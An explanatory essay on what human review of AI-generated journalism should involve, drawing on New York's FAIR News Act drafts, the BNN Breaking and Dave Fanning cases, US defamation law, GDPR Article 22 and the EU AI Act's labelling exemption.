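# What "direct editorial control" must mean for a human reviewer of AI-generated journalism

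## Where the phrase comes from and what it leaves undefined

In human review of AI-generated journalism, a person examines a news text written by a generative AI system and decides whether to publish it. Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, produce new text, images or sound in response to an instruction. Newsrooms began to write rules for these tools soon after ChatGPT became public in 2022. Reuters, the CBC and *The Guardian* had issued theirs by the summer of 2023, according to Ethics and Journalism's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026), and a growing number of outlets have followed.

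Jon Schleuss, president of the journalists' union NewsGuild-CWA, told Ethics and Journalism that news organisations can change their own guidelines at will and that nobody can enforce them. Unions have therefore bargained for AI safeguards in their contracts. In New York they also backed the FAIR News Act, a bill whose first version would have made human review a legal duty.

The phrase "direct editorial control" comes from press coverage of that bill in June 2026, which used it to describe the employee who would have to review AI-assisted news before release. The phrase appears in none of the three versions of the bill that the New York State Senate printed, although it reads like a legal standard, and the version that the legislature passed contains no review duty. Anyone who wants to hold a newsroom to the phrase has to work out its meaning from what a reviewer does.

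### From source material to publication

Hoodline's story about the bill, *Albany Targets ‘Robot Reporters’ As New York Moves To Out AI* (2026), is a convenient example. It appeared on 9 June labelled "AI Assisted". Readers cannot learn from that label how much of the text a machine wrote or who checked it. The steps below are therefore the general ones for a story of this kind, and Hoodline's published wording illustrates where an error can enter and where a person could have caught it.

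First, a journalist or an automated feed gathers source material. In June 2026, a writer covering the bill could draw on the sponsors' February press release, news reports that repeated it, and the text the legislature had just passed. The release described a duty of human review, but the passed text contained no such duty. If the writer had only the release and the older reports, the error would already be in the source material before the system generated any text.

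Next, somebody writes the prompt, the instruction that the system receives with the material. It might specify 500 words in plain language with a source for every claim. An editor can write a prompt for one story or reuse a single prompt for thousands, and a weakness in a reused prompt can recur in every story. The system then generates the text. A *machine draft* is a news text that a generative AI system has written wholly or mainly and that nobody has yet approved.

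The *reviewer* is the person who decides, before publication, whether a machine draft runs and in what form. A *formal check* covers only spelling, layout and procedure. *Substantive review* is a competent person's examination of what the text says, including its accuracy, sourcing and fairness. Hoodline's story would do well on a formal check because it has clean prose, clear subheadings and named sources, but it would do badly on a substantive review. The story says the passed bill requires review by a human with editorial control, disclosure to newsroom staff and safeguards for confidential sources. The passed text, which is less than three pages long, includes none of these. The story also dates the vote to Monday, 8 June, but FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking service, lists Senate passage on Thursday, 4 June and Assembly passage the next day. A reviewer with the bill and its list of actions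 open could have found all of these errors in a few minutes.

Approval is the decision that follows the check, when the reviewer can change the draft, hold it back or publish it. Once the story is published, any remaining faults are visible to readers. *Unedited approval* is a decision to publish a machine draft exactly as the system produced it. *Editorial control* is the power to decide what an outlet publishes and in what form. *Editorial responsibility*, which is separate, belongs to the person or organisation that answers legally and publicly for what the outlet publishes.

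Organisations can also check machine drafts without making a decision on each one. In *sampling review*, somebody examines a portion of the drafts and infers the quality of the rest. An outlet with 200 machine drafts a day might have an editor read 20 of them. That can give a fair estimate of how well the system is doing, but nobody has made a decision about the other 180. Correction after publication begins when a reader, a source or an editor notices a fault in a story, and people who have already read the story may never see the correction. Newsrooms that promise an editor reviews AI content before it runs are promising to review every item before publication, which neither sampling nor later correction does.

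Straight Arrow's *New York wants cigarette-style labels on AI-generated fake news* describes an article that the website National Today ran two days after Senator Patricia Fahy introduced the New York bill. The article was headlined "New York Passes Law Regulating AI in News and Entertainment" and claimed that the law had already taken effect. Straight Arrow calls the site a content farm and doubts that the bylined author exists. No one stopped the story, though checking the legislature's own page for the bill would have been enough to do so.

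### How the wording changed

New York's lawmakers had tried to regulate this before. In May 2024 Senator James Skoufis introduced bill S9542. Its text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2024), would have barred newspapers, magazines and periodicals from publishing anything that AI had wholly or partly produced or edited "without significant human oversight". Skoufis did not define that phrase, specify who had to do the overseeing or set a penalty. He also used it in one of the bill's five alternative definitions of artificial intelligence, which covers systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without such oversight. Under that definition, a publisher could argue that supervising a program takes it outside the law, because the lack of oversight is part of what makes it AI. The other four definitions close that gap, but none clarifies what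 "significant" means. The bill never left the Senate's Consumer Protection Committee, according to New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9542* (2024). Skoufis later co-sponsored the FAIR News Act.

Fahy introduced that act on 7 July 2025 as Senate bill S8451. The first version, New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), required employers to tell newsroom workers how they used generative AI, required labels for the public, protected journalists' jobs and confidential sources, and forbade training AI on journalists' work without their consent. Section 1154 also required a "human worker" to review, before publication, any news content that generative AI had created "in whole or in material part". That worker needed the authority to "approve, deny, or modify any decision recommended or made by the automated system".

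This is the most precise description of the reviewer in any of the bills, but it fits news awkwardly because a system that writes an article has not obviously recommended or made a decision. The wording better suits software that ranks job applicants or flags insurance claims, and the same print does define automated tools for employment decisions. In a newsroom, it would most naturally mean that the worker must be able to publish the draft, refuse it or change it. Section 1154 set out the reviewer's powers but used only the word "reviewed" for what the reviewer had to do. The print attached no penalty to a breach.

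Assemblymember Nily Rozic introduced a companion bill, A8962, in August 2025. Open States' *Enacts the New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* dates the Assembly's first amended print to 19 December. That print still has section 1154, according to the section list in New York State Assembly Bill A8962B (2025), a Senate web page showing the Assembly's successive prints.

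The two sponsors presented the bill to the press on 2 February 2026. New York State Senate's *Fahy, Rozic Introduce NY FAIR NEWS Act to Protect Journalists* (2026) described the reviewer as "a human employee with editorial control". These words look like the sponsors' paraphrase of section 1154 rather than a quotation from another text, because New York State Assembly's *A08962 Summary* listed the Assembly's amended print as the same as the Senate's original at the time. The paraphrase was looser than the section because it replaced three listed powers with the general term "editorial control", but it was also narrower because it replaced "worker", which could include a freelance editor, with "employee".

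Supporters spread the paraphrase and added to it. In the spring of 2026 the unions collected their letters to lawmakers in Writers Guild of America East's *NY FAIR News Act Combined Support Memos* (2026). Several letters repeat the phrase "human employee with editorial control". The Freelancers Union wrote of "meaningful human editorial oversight", and the NewsGuild of New York of "mandatory human editorial oversight of any published news content". Taken literally, the NewsGuild's wording would cover stories produced without AI. The business site PYMNTS repeated "with editorial control" from an analysis by Nieman Lab, a publication about the news industry.

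The word "direct" appears on 10 June 2026, five days after the final vote. *New York Legislative Milestone NY FAIR News Act Mandates Public AI Disclosure* (Anochie, 2026), published on the website TechStory, says that "a human employee with direct editorial control must review and sign off". It is unclear whether Anochie coined the phrase or took it from somewhere else. The article is weak evidence of the bill's content, since it also wrongly presents the staff disclosures, the source safeguards and the ban on displacing workers as parts of the passed text. The added words are still useful. "Direct" suggests that the reviewer personally has power over the story, which would exclude an executive who sets policy for an automated feed and never opens a draft. "Sign off" adds an act of approval that somebody could record. Neither idea has legal force, because the duty they describe was no longer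 in the bill by then.

### What the legislature passed

The New York State Senate dropped the review duty in the last days before the vote. BillTrack50's *NY S08451* dates print A to 28 May 2026 and print B to 1 June. In print A the Senate kept the labelling rule and deleted the other requirements: section 1154, the disclosures to staff, the job protections, the consent rule for training and the safeguards for sources. It also kept the definition of automated employment tools, although no remaining section used it. In print B the Senate removed that definition and added enforcement. The Attorney General may ask a court for an injunction, and the court may impose a civil penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. None of the three Senate prints contains the word "editorial".

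Both chambers approved Print B, the Senate by 53 votes to 7 and the Assembly by 130 to 1, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature*. Print B requires a conspicuous notice on news content that generative AI has "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created", except content eligible for copyright registration. For audio, the notice must be spoken at the start.

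Readers can learn from the notice required by print B how a text was produced, but not whether anyone examined it. An outlet could publish a machine draft that no person had read and comply fully by putting the notice at the top. An outlet whose editor had checked every sentence of a similar draft would have to print the same notice, unless the copyright exception applied. Diane Kennedy, president of the New York News Publishers Association, complained to Straight Arrow that even an accurate AI-generated story would need the label.

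The threshold for the label also differs from the earlier threshold for review. Skoufis's bill covered text that AI had partly produced or edited, section 1154 covered text that AI had created in "material part", and print B covers only what AI has "substantially" created. During the floor debate, The Post-Journal reports, Fahy said that help such as spell-checking does not count, while Senator George Borrello pressed her on who would decide what does. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, similarly asked in Ethics and Journalism whether using AI to polish grammar or do research is acceptable. For a review duty, the answer would determine which stories need a reviewer.

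Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the FAIR News Act (S8451-B), which would take effect on the sixtieth day after becoming law. On 4 November, NYPIRG, a public-interest group, counted 388 bills still awaiting her decision and named S8451-B among those it wanted her to approve (*With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate*, 2026). By 23 November she had acted on a batch of 61, signing 40 and vetoing 21 (Clark, *Full list*, 2026). News coverage up to early December reports neither a signature nor a veto for the FAIR News Act.

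Hochul's other decisions on AI point both ways. In June The Post-Journal thought she was likely to sign the FAIR News Act, citing her support for a law on AI-generated performers in advertising. In late November she signed a five-year ban on chatbot toys, according to WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026). Days earlier she had vetoed a bill that would have made AI platforms warn users of possible inaccuracy. She called it "inflexible" and warned of constitutional problems, WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports. Free-press groups also raise constitutional objections to the FAIR News Act, but it covers only news content, while the vetoed bill covered all generative AI systems, so the veto is a weak guide to what she will do. Hochul also sometimes signs a bill in exchange for changes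 that lawmakers agree to pass the following year; Clark counts at least five such deals in the November batch. Unless such a deal changes this bill, it will not require human review of AI-written news even if she signs it.

### What no version defined

Nobody who drafted, promoted or reported on these bills specified how closely the reviewer must look. Section 1154 used the word "reviewed", S9542 used "significant", and the Freelancers Union used "meaningful". Suppose one editor of Hoodline's story corrected a comma and shortened the headline, while another opened the bill and found that the review clause was missing. Both would have reviewed the story in the ordinary sense, and both could fairly claim to have done their duty under the 2025 text.

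It is just as unclear whether approving a draft without edits counts as a review. Section 1154 put "approve" first among the reviewer's powers, so its drafters evidently expected some drafts to run unchanged. But the section called for a review by someone with the power to approve, and a person can use that power without reading the text. The reviewer of an unchanged draft may have checked every claim and found no fault, or may never have looked at it. The published story is the same either way, and none of the texts stated how to tell the two cases apart.

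None of them limited how many stories one person may review, either, or set a minimum time per story or a ratio of editors to output. An editor who approves 480 machine drafts in an eight-hour shift has one minute for each. If that editor had the authority to approve, deny or modify every draft, section 1154 offered no clear ground for objecting.

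## Authority to stop a story and responsibility for running it

Section 1154 of the bill that the New York State Senate printed in July 2025 would have given the reviewer power to approve, deny or modify. An employer can write those powers into a job description and still penalize the reviewer for using them. A reviewer's *authority* is the power to reject, change or delay a machine draft. It is *formal* when the outlet's rules and software allow the reviewer to do these things, and *usable* when the reviewer can also do them in good faith without losing pay, work or standing.

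The definition should include the power to delay a story, which section 1154 left out. Suppose a machine draft says a named restaurant owner faces a fraud charge, and the court office that could confirm the charge opens at nine the next morning. At eleven at night the reviewer cannot know whether to reject the draft, correct it or run it, so the sensible decision is to wait. If the software publishes every draft automatically after thirty minutes, the reviewer cannot wait.

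### Power on paper and power in use

A contractor rejects a draft because she cannot find the source of a quotation, and an hour later her manager publishes it anyway. This episode alone is weak evidence that she lacks the authority to stop a story, since senior editors overrule junior ones in every newsroom and are sometimes right. Better evidence is whether the manager considered her reason before overruling her, how often this happens, and whether she still gets shifts afterwards. Contractors are vulnerable because an outlet can stop offering them work without dismissing them or giving a reason.

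Former staff of BNN Breaking describe something close to this in The New York Times' *The life, death and rebirth of an AI-generated news outlet* (2024). The entrepreneur Gurbaksh Chahal started BNN, a Hong Kong news site, in 2022. Most of the staff were freelancers with little experience, in countries such as Pakistan, Egypt and Nigeria, where pay of about $1,000 a month was attractive. They put other outlets' articles into a generative AI tool, which paraphrased them, and at first they had to "validate" its output by checking for errors. Drafts that nobody had checked ran under a generic byline such as "BNN Newsroom". Then the tool began to produce hundreds or even thousands of stories a day, and Chahal told Hemin Bakir, a journalist in Iraq, to focus on stories with many readers. Staff did not want their names on purely AI-generated stories, but Chahal insisted, and the tool began to assign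 their names at random.

Chahal and the company did not answer the newspaper's requests for comment, so the account relies on former employees and screenshots of their WhatsApp messages. The employees lost an argument about bylines, not about whether to publish a draft they had rejected. Still, they could correct only the drafts they opened, and could not keep unopened drafts off the site or their own names off those drafts.

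A quota can remove a reviewer's authority without anybody overruling her. Suppose an editor must publish 40 stories in a shift and receives 44 machine drafts. She is allowed to reject any of them, but she will miss her quota if she rejects more than four, however bad the drafts are. If six contain faults that she cannot repair before the shift ends, she has to publish at least two of them or miss the quota. A manager could remove this particular conflict by counting the drafts she has dealt with instead of the stories she has published, so that rejections count too.

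The editor who can only press accept or reject is a harder case. In *Confessions of an AI Editor*, Diya Isha (2026) recalls working for a literary services start-up whose founder thought that, ideally, each text would arrive with its changes already marked and the editor would only need to accept or reject them. Isha, one colleague and an intern once had three days to line-edit a 150,000-word dissertation with the company's AI tool, or nearly 17,000 words per person per day. When Isha told her boss that this was impossible, her boss replied that she was thinking like a "manual editor". Isha read no more than a paragraph of the dissertation.

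Her essay is one person's recollection of a business that edited books and policy papers, written about two years after she left. The tools have improved since. But the company chose the deadline, which was realistic only if the editors accepted nearly every change, so Isha could make very little use of her formal power to refuse one.

Editorial control includes deciding the form in which a story runs, so a reviewer with only approve and reject buttons has just part of it, even with plenty of time. She can stop a false story, but she can't save one that has nine sound paragraphs and one false one. In Hoodline's story about the New York bill, a reviewer who could edit could have deleted the sentence about human review and kept the rest. With only the two buttons, she would have had to reject the whole story or publish the error. Letting her send the draft back with instructions would fix most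 of this problem, as long as the corrected version returned to her before it ran.

### What "direct" could add

"Direct" in Anochie's phrase most naturally means that the reviewer must act personally on the particular story. This reading fits ordinary delegation well. An editor-in-chief leaves the sports pages to a sports editor, who opens each story and decides on it, so the sports editor has direct control. The reading fits less well when work is divided, as when a fact-checker, a lawyer and a desk editor each examine part of a sensitive investigation. The desk editor who approves it need not repeat the lawyer's work, but she must open the text and know what her colleagues checked.

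"Direct" could also mean that only the reviewer can publish the story, but hardly any newsroom would meet that standard. Night editors take over from day editors, people fall ill, and an editor-in-chief can normally run a story that a deputy would have held. Exclusive control would let every reviewer veto her own boss. A weaker but workable standard is that no draft may reach the public without some reviewer's decision. If the managing editor overrules the contractor, the managing editor becomes the reviewer of that story and has to examine it as one. BNN would have failed even this standard, because its unchecked drafts could be published by a separate route.

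Under a third reading, the reviewer may not hand the task to another AI system. Newsrooms have good reasons to use a second system that compares a draft with its source documents and marks the mismatches. An editor still makes the decision if she reads the draft alongside those marks, but she leaves it to software if she approves whatever the second system passes, even under her own login. Delegating to a colleague is different because a sub-editor can explain a bad decision and answer for it.

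The second system might catch more errors than a tired editor does. That would be a good reason for the outlet to use it and to tell readers that it checks its stories automatically, but it would not make a promise of human control true.

The most useful reading of "direct" is the personal one, combined with the weak form of exclusivity and the bar on automatic approval. Under this reading, a person must decide on each draft individually, and nobody's approval can follow automatically from a program's. "Direct" then requires more than authority, since a reviewer can have full authority over a story and never use it.

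### Control in European and British law

European lawmakers have used a similar phrase for years. The Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which covers television and video services, defines editorial responsibility as "effective control" over the selection of programmes and their organisation in a schedule or catalogue. Member states may define effective control further. The European Media Freedom Act of 2024 contains a similar definition that also covers press publications.

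The definition is meant to help regulators identify the company that provides a media service. A broadcaster that buys a finished film has effective control because it chooses when to show the film, even though it cannot change a scene. By analogy, an editor with only an accept button and a reject button would also have enough control. A company could meet the standard through its general policies, without anyone examining each item. Effective control therefore helps identify the responsible organisation, but it is a poor description of what a reviewer does. Under the directive, a company can also have editorial responsibility without necessarily being liable for the content under national law.

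Data-protection law deals more directly with the individual reviewer. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A lender might try to avoid the rule by paying an employee to click "confirm" on each refusal. But under joint guidelines that Europe's national data-protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, oversight counts only if it is meaningful and comes from someone with the "authority and competence to change the decision", who should also consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the computer's result without influencing it does not count.

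The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that the agency's calculation of a credit score can itself be the automated decision when a lender draws strongly on the score. The lender's employee took the last step, but the score had largely determined the outcome. An editor who approves whatever a checking program passes is in much the same position as that employee.

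Parliament rewrote the UK's version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act also loosened the limits on automated decisions that use no sensitive data, so fewer decisions now need meaningful human involvement.

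The EU guidelines and the UK Act both treat a decision as automated if human involvement is only token, a rule that Section 1154 lacked. The same principle suits newsrooms too. If an editor approves a draft without opening it, the outlet should describe the story as unreviewed.

Other parts of the analogy fail. A loan decision has a simple result, so a reviewer who can reverse a refusal has the power she needs. A news story may contain thirty separate claims, and a reviewer who can only reverse the decision to publish cannot correct one of them. The reviewer of a machine draft therefore also needs the authority to change its text.

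A loan applicant knows about the refusal, can ask for a human to look at it and can contest the result. Human intervention can come after the automated decision because the lender can still grant the loan. Readers of a false story usually don't know that there is anything to contest, and later intervention cannot undo their having read it. The person the story is about may be the last to hear of it. For news, a human therefore has to intervene before publication, whether or not anybody asks. Article 22 would rarely apply to a news story in any case, because publishing an article about someone is not normally a decision about that person in the GDPR's sense. The GDPR also requires member states to make exemptions for journalism where free expression needs them.

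### Fault when nobody read the draft

Responsibility concerns what happens after publication. The EU AI Act makes editorial responsibility one condition of an exemption from labelling, but American courts have developed much more detailed rules about blame through defamation law. Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. In the United States, the claimant usually also has to prove fault, and the degree of fault required depends on who the claimant is.

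In most states, a private person must prove negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. A public official or public figure must prove "actual malice", which the Supreme Court defined in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) as knowledge that the statement was false or reckless disregard of whether it was. Bernie Rhodes, a media lawyer, argues in The Daily Upside's *When AI Hallucinations Amount to Defamation, Who's Liable?* that the same rules apply when a machine generates the statement. He describes actual malice as intent, which is too narrow because recklessness is enough.

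The leading case on recklessness is *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968). Phil St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, gave a televised speech in which he read out a union member's sworn answers, which falsely implicated Herman Thompson, a deputy sheriff, in improper payments. St. Amant had not investigated the charge, and Thompson won in the state's highest court. The US Supreme Court reversed. Justice Byron White wrote that the claimant needed evidence that the publisher "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth of the statement. It was not enough that a prudent person would have investigated before publishing.

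Suppose that a reviewer approves a machine draft unread, and the draft falsely accuses somebody of theft. If that person is a private individual in a state that applies ordinary negligence, a jury could easily find the outlet negligent, because a reasonable publisher reads an accusation of crime before printing it. The outlet's own promise of human review would be evidence against it. The outlet might argue that it relied on the system as newspapers rely on a news agency, since courts in a number of states excuse a newspaper that reprints a reputable agency's story with no reason to suspect a mistake. But an agency's reporters and editors have already worked on the story, while nobody has examined an unread machine draft.

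New York law gives publishers more protection. Since *Chapadeau v. Utica Observer-Dispatch* (1975), private claimants there have had to prove gross irresponsibility when the story concerns a matter of public interest. In 2020 the legislature raised the requirement to actual malice for many such suits.

Where actual malice is the test, it can oddly favor a reviewer who never opens the draft, because that reviewer has had no doubts about anything in it. Reading the accusation, doubting it and publishing it anyway gives the claimant a case. White conceded in *St. Amant* that critics could say his test "puts a premium on ignorance", but he accepted that drawback to protect debate about public affairs.

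The premium has limits. White added that a publisher's claim of good faith would probably fail if the story rested wholly on an unverified anonymous phone call, if the charge was wildly improbable, or if there were obvious reasons to doubt the informant. A claimant would argue that there are obvious reasons to doubt a generative system, because such systems sometimes invent facts and quotations. The outlet would answer that human reporters make mistakes too, and that knowing a system sometimes errs is different from doubting a particular accusation. That answer seems stronger if the outlet has only general evidence of errors, but it would be weak if the reviewer knew that the same system had invented a criminal charge the week before.

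In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) the Supreme Court also distinguished a failure to investigate from a deliberate avoidance of the truth. An Ohio newspaper had not interviewed the witness best able to confirm or refute its story, or listened to a recording that the claimant had given it. The Court upheld the verdict against the paper. A manager who told reviewers to leave drafts unopened so that nobody could form doubts would risk a finding of deliberate avoidance too.

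A claimant must also identify a person whose state of mind counts. In *Sullivan*, the newspaper's own files contained stories that contradicted parts of the advertisement at issue, but the Court said this did not prove that the people responsible for publishing the advertisement knew it was false. A reviewer who never read a machine draft may have no belief about whether it is true, and the claimant would then have to look at whoever decided to publish it unread. The Supreme Court has never applied these rules to an editor who approved machine text, so all of this is inference from older cases.

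An editor who investigates a story and then publishes in good faith can be in a better legal position than one who has no evidence of having checked it. In April 2026, for example, Judge Gayles dismissed Donald Trump's suit against *The Wall Street Journal* over a story about a lewd drawing that Trump called a fake. According to Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up* (2026), the judge found significant evidence that the paper had tried to find out whether the drawing was genuine. He also held that Trump's denial did not show that the paper had serious doubts.

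American lawsuits over AI falsehoods have so far given little guidance on reviewers. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) discusses claims against OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Google, the companies behind the systems. In the best-known case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Riehl checked, found that the claim was false and never published it. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) calls the grounds relatively conventional, and the ruling left larger questions about liability unresolved.

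The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that its output might be wrong. *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*, a University of Florida paper, presents the ruling as a sign that judges hesitate to impose liability unless a human intended the falsehood or republished it. When a newsroom runs a machine draft, a human is republishing it. The warnings that helped OpenAI could then count against the newsroom, because its editors had been told to check the output.

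### The suit over the BNN article

The case of Dave Fanning, a well-known Irish broadcaster, raises the same issues in Ireland, under different law. On 11 October 2023 MSN, Microsoft's news portal, carried a BNN article headed "Prominent Irish broadcaster faces trial over alleged sexual misconduct", with a photograph of Fanning. The man on trial was someone else, whom the media could not name. A BNN employee told The New York Times that a chatbot had paraphrased another site's article, and the newspaper presumes that the software then added a picture to match the words "prominent Irish broadcaster". The story was on the default homepage of Irish users of Microsoft's Edge browser for some hours.

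The mistake came from pairing an article about an unnamed man with a picture of a famous one. A reviewer who saw only the text could not have noticed it, so authority over a story has to include the headline and the photograph. Anyone in Ireland who saw the whole page before publication could have recognised Fanning and asked why his picture was there.

The article came down on 12 October after Fanning's solicitor contacted Microsoft. In January 2024 the case reached the High Court, where his barrister called it "the new frontier of libel law", according to The Irish Times' *RTÉ's Dave Fanning initiates defamation case after his photo appeared in article* (2024). Mr Justice Cian Ferriter allowed Fanning to serve the proceedings on BNN in Hong Kong. Solicitors for Microsoft's Irish subsidiary had already accepted service. The judge adjourned for a week an application to serve the American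 parent company, because he saw no initial evidence that the parent itself had published the article.

Irish law does not require Fanning to prove fault, so he does not have to show what any editor knew or doubted. A publisher there is liable for a defamatory statement unless it can establish a defence. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary has set out the defence that it was only an intermediary under the EU's e-commerce directive, which can protect companies that store or pass on other people's material. Fanning's barrister told the judge that the court needed to know who writes and selects the content on MSN, which is in substance the question of effective control over selection. Microsoft told The New York Times that it used both automated systems and human review to curate MSN, but did not say which had chosen this story.

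The suit was still pending in November 2025, when its status was last reported. Fanning wanted it to go to trial and Microsoft declined to comment, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025). BNN had stopped publishing in April 2024, so a judgment against it might be hard to collect. No court has yet decided who was responsible for the article.

### Who takes the blame

Readers had already blamed Kasturi Chakraborty, a journalist in India whose byline was on the article. One person wrote to tell her that she should be "utterly ashamed". She says that the tool generated the story and attached her name to it at random, and that she neither wrote nor approved it.

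A human reviewer can end up in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, where people wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system's behaviour. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human in a complex automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation.

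Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident. The operators did make mistakes, but Elish objects that the public account blamed only them and overlooked the control room's design and the managers' decisions.

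Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, and neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. They had less than four and a half minutes to recover. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on other planes. American aviation rules nevertheless make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Elish observes that manufacturers have spread control between pilots and machines while responsibility has stayed with the pilot in command.

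She also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s a fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the manufacturer. The technician could not have known anything was wrong, and investigators had spent months on the cause by the time the accidents became widely known. Newsroom reviewers have less protection from blame, because the false sentence was on the screen in plain language and their approval comes right before publication. Outsiders can see that the reviewer might have caught the error, but not that she had one minute, or a quota, or a manager who overruled her last three rejections. Isha remembers that when the tool invented something, her own company partly blamed the human for bungling the prompt.

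Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, and not about legal liability. Her article opens with the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In that case, the legal outcome later matched the public perception. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. In defamation cases, the publishing company is normally the main target and usually pays for its employees. A claimant can also sue the individual editor, and a freelance contract may leave the freelancer to pay.

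Editors can fairly reply that a named reviewer is better than none. A reader with a complaint can write to her, she can explain what she checked, and the prospect of embarrassment gives her a reason to check the story. Elish accepts part of this, calling it reasonable to hold humans accountable because society cannot hold a machine to account in a way that serves justice. Without a named reviewer, an outlet could blame "the system" for every mistake, and readers could not pursue their complaints any further.

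The reply works only if the named person had usable authority. Chakraborty's byline gave angry readers someone to complain to, but she could not have told them why BNN ran the story, and she had no power to prevent the next one. If a manager publishes a draft over a contractor's rejection, the manager should answer for it. If an editor runs a bad story to meet a quota, she shares responsibility with whoever set the quota. An editor who could only approve or reject a story can answer for approving it, but somebody else chose not to let her correct it.

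An outlet could therefore name both the reviewer who approved the story and the senior editor who set the conditions of her work. Journalists receive abuse, and some will not want their names on every machine draft they approve. In that case, the outlet can print only the senior editor's name and keep the reviewer's in its own records.

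## Substantive review as European law defines it

A reviewer with full authority over a story can still approve it without reading it. The New York bills did not specify what she should do before approving it, but the European Commission has done so in its guidance on a labeling rule.

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires an organisation that publishes text to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose if AI generated or manipulated the text. The organisation is exempt if the text has undergone "a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50*, a legal summary, follows the Act's wording closely here.

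Both conditions must hold. Another legal summary, Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, wrongly presents them as alternatives. It says the exception covers text that has had human review and editorial approval, *or* text for which a legal person assumes responsibility. Under that reading, a company could leave the label off thousands of unread drafts just by announcing that it takes responsibility for them.

### A condition for leaving out the label

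Under Article 50(4), a website needs a reviewer only for the AI-generated drafts it wants to publish without a label. It may publish 500 unread drafts a day about council decisions if it labels every one.

In New York, section 1154 would have made review compulsory, but the version the legislature passed would make the label compulsory instead. In the EU, the publisher can choose between the two. European readers can't infer much from a missing label, because the story may be entirely human work, a reviewed machine draft, or an unreviewed one from an outlet that is breaking the law. A label doesn't prove that nobody read the story either, since an outlet may label reviewed text voluntarily.

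The rule covers most news. The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), which contains the guidelines of 20 July, counts a text as published if a fairly large number of unrelated people could read it, even behind a paywall. A text informs the public if it aims to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, the courts, health, the environment and consumer safety, as well as any economic or cultural development that people might debate. The Commission's examples include an AI summary of an article about a town council, a lifestyle article comparing diets for a disease, and a weather institute's storm warning on social media. The rule doesn't cover a fantasy novel or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it.

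The duty rests on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the AI system under its own authority. That is normally the outlet, and its journalists and freelancers are not separate deployers. An outlet outside the EU is also a deployer if it foresees that people in the EU will read its AI text. A platform that only carries other people's articles is not a deployer. If the rule had applied in 2023, BNN would have had to label its paraphrased article about Dave Fanning's supposed trial or have somebody review it. MSN would have had no such duty if it only distributed the article.

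### What the Commission expects of a reviewer

The Act does not define human review or editorial control. The European Commission describes human review as the "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by one or more people, who must have relevant knowledge of the subject and professional judgement about it. They must at least fact-check the content, so an editor who reads a draft for tone, balance and logic but checks none of its facts has not done enough.

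The Commission does not say how the reviewer must check facts, or whether she must trace every claim to a source or only the ones that could do harm. It also does not require a particular job title or qualification. A freelance pensions specialist would be a good choice to review a draft about pensions, unlike a football editor with no knowledge of pension law.

This definition does not specify whether the reviewer has any power over publication. One of the Commission's examples is academic peer review, where the reviewer usually advises an editor who then decides. That power is part of editorial control, which a responsible editorial entity, such as an editor-in-chief, must exercise "in practice". The entity must have the authority to approve, alter or reject the substance of the text on substantive grounds, such as the accuracy of the information or the trustworthiness of the sources.

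"Approve, alter or reject" closely matches section 1154's "approve, deny, or modify". But the Commission also asks that the reviewer actually use this authority, and do so for reasons that concern the content. An editor who rejects a draft because it is 200 words too long has used her authority without examining what the draft says.

The Commission then lists checks that cannot qualify as either human review or editorial control:

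- superficial, purely formal or procedural checks, such as correcting spelling or grammar
- the mere existence of an editorial policy
- automated review processes
- cursory approval without substantive engagement

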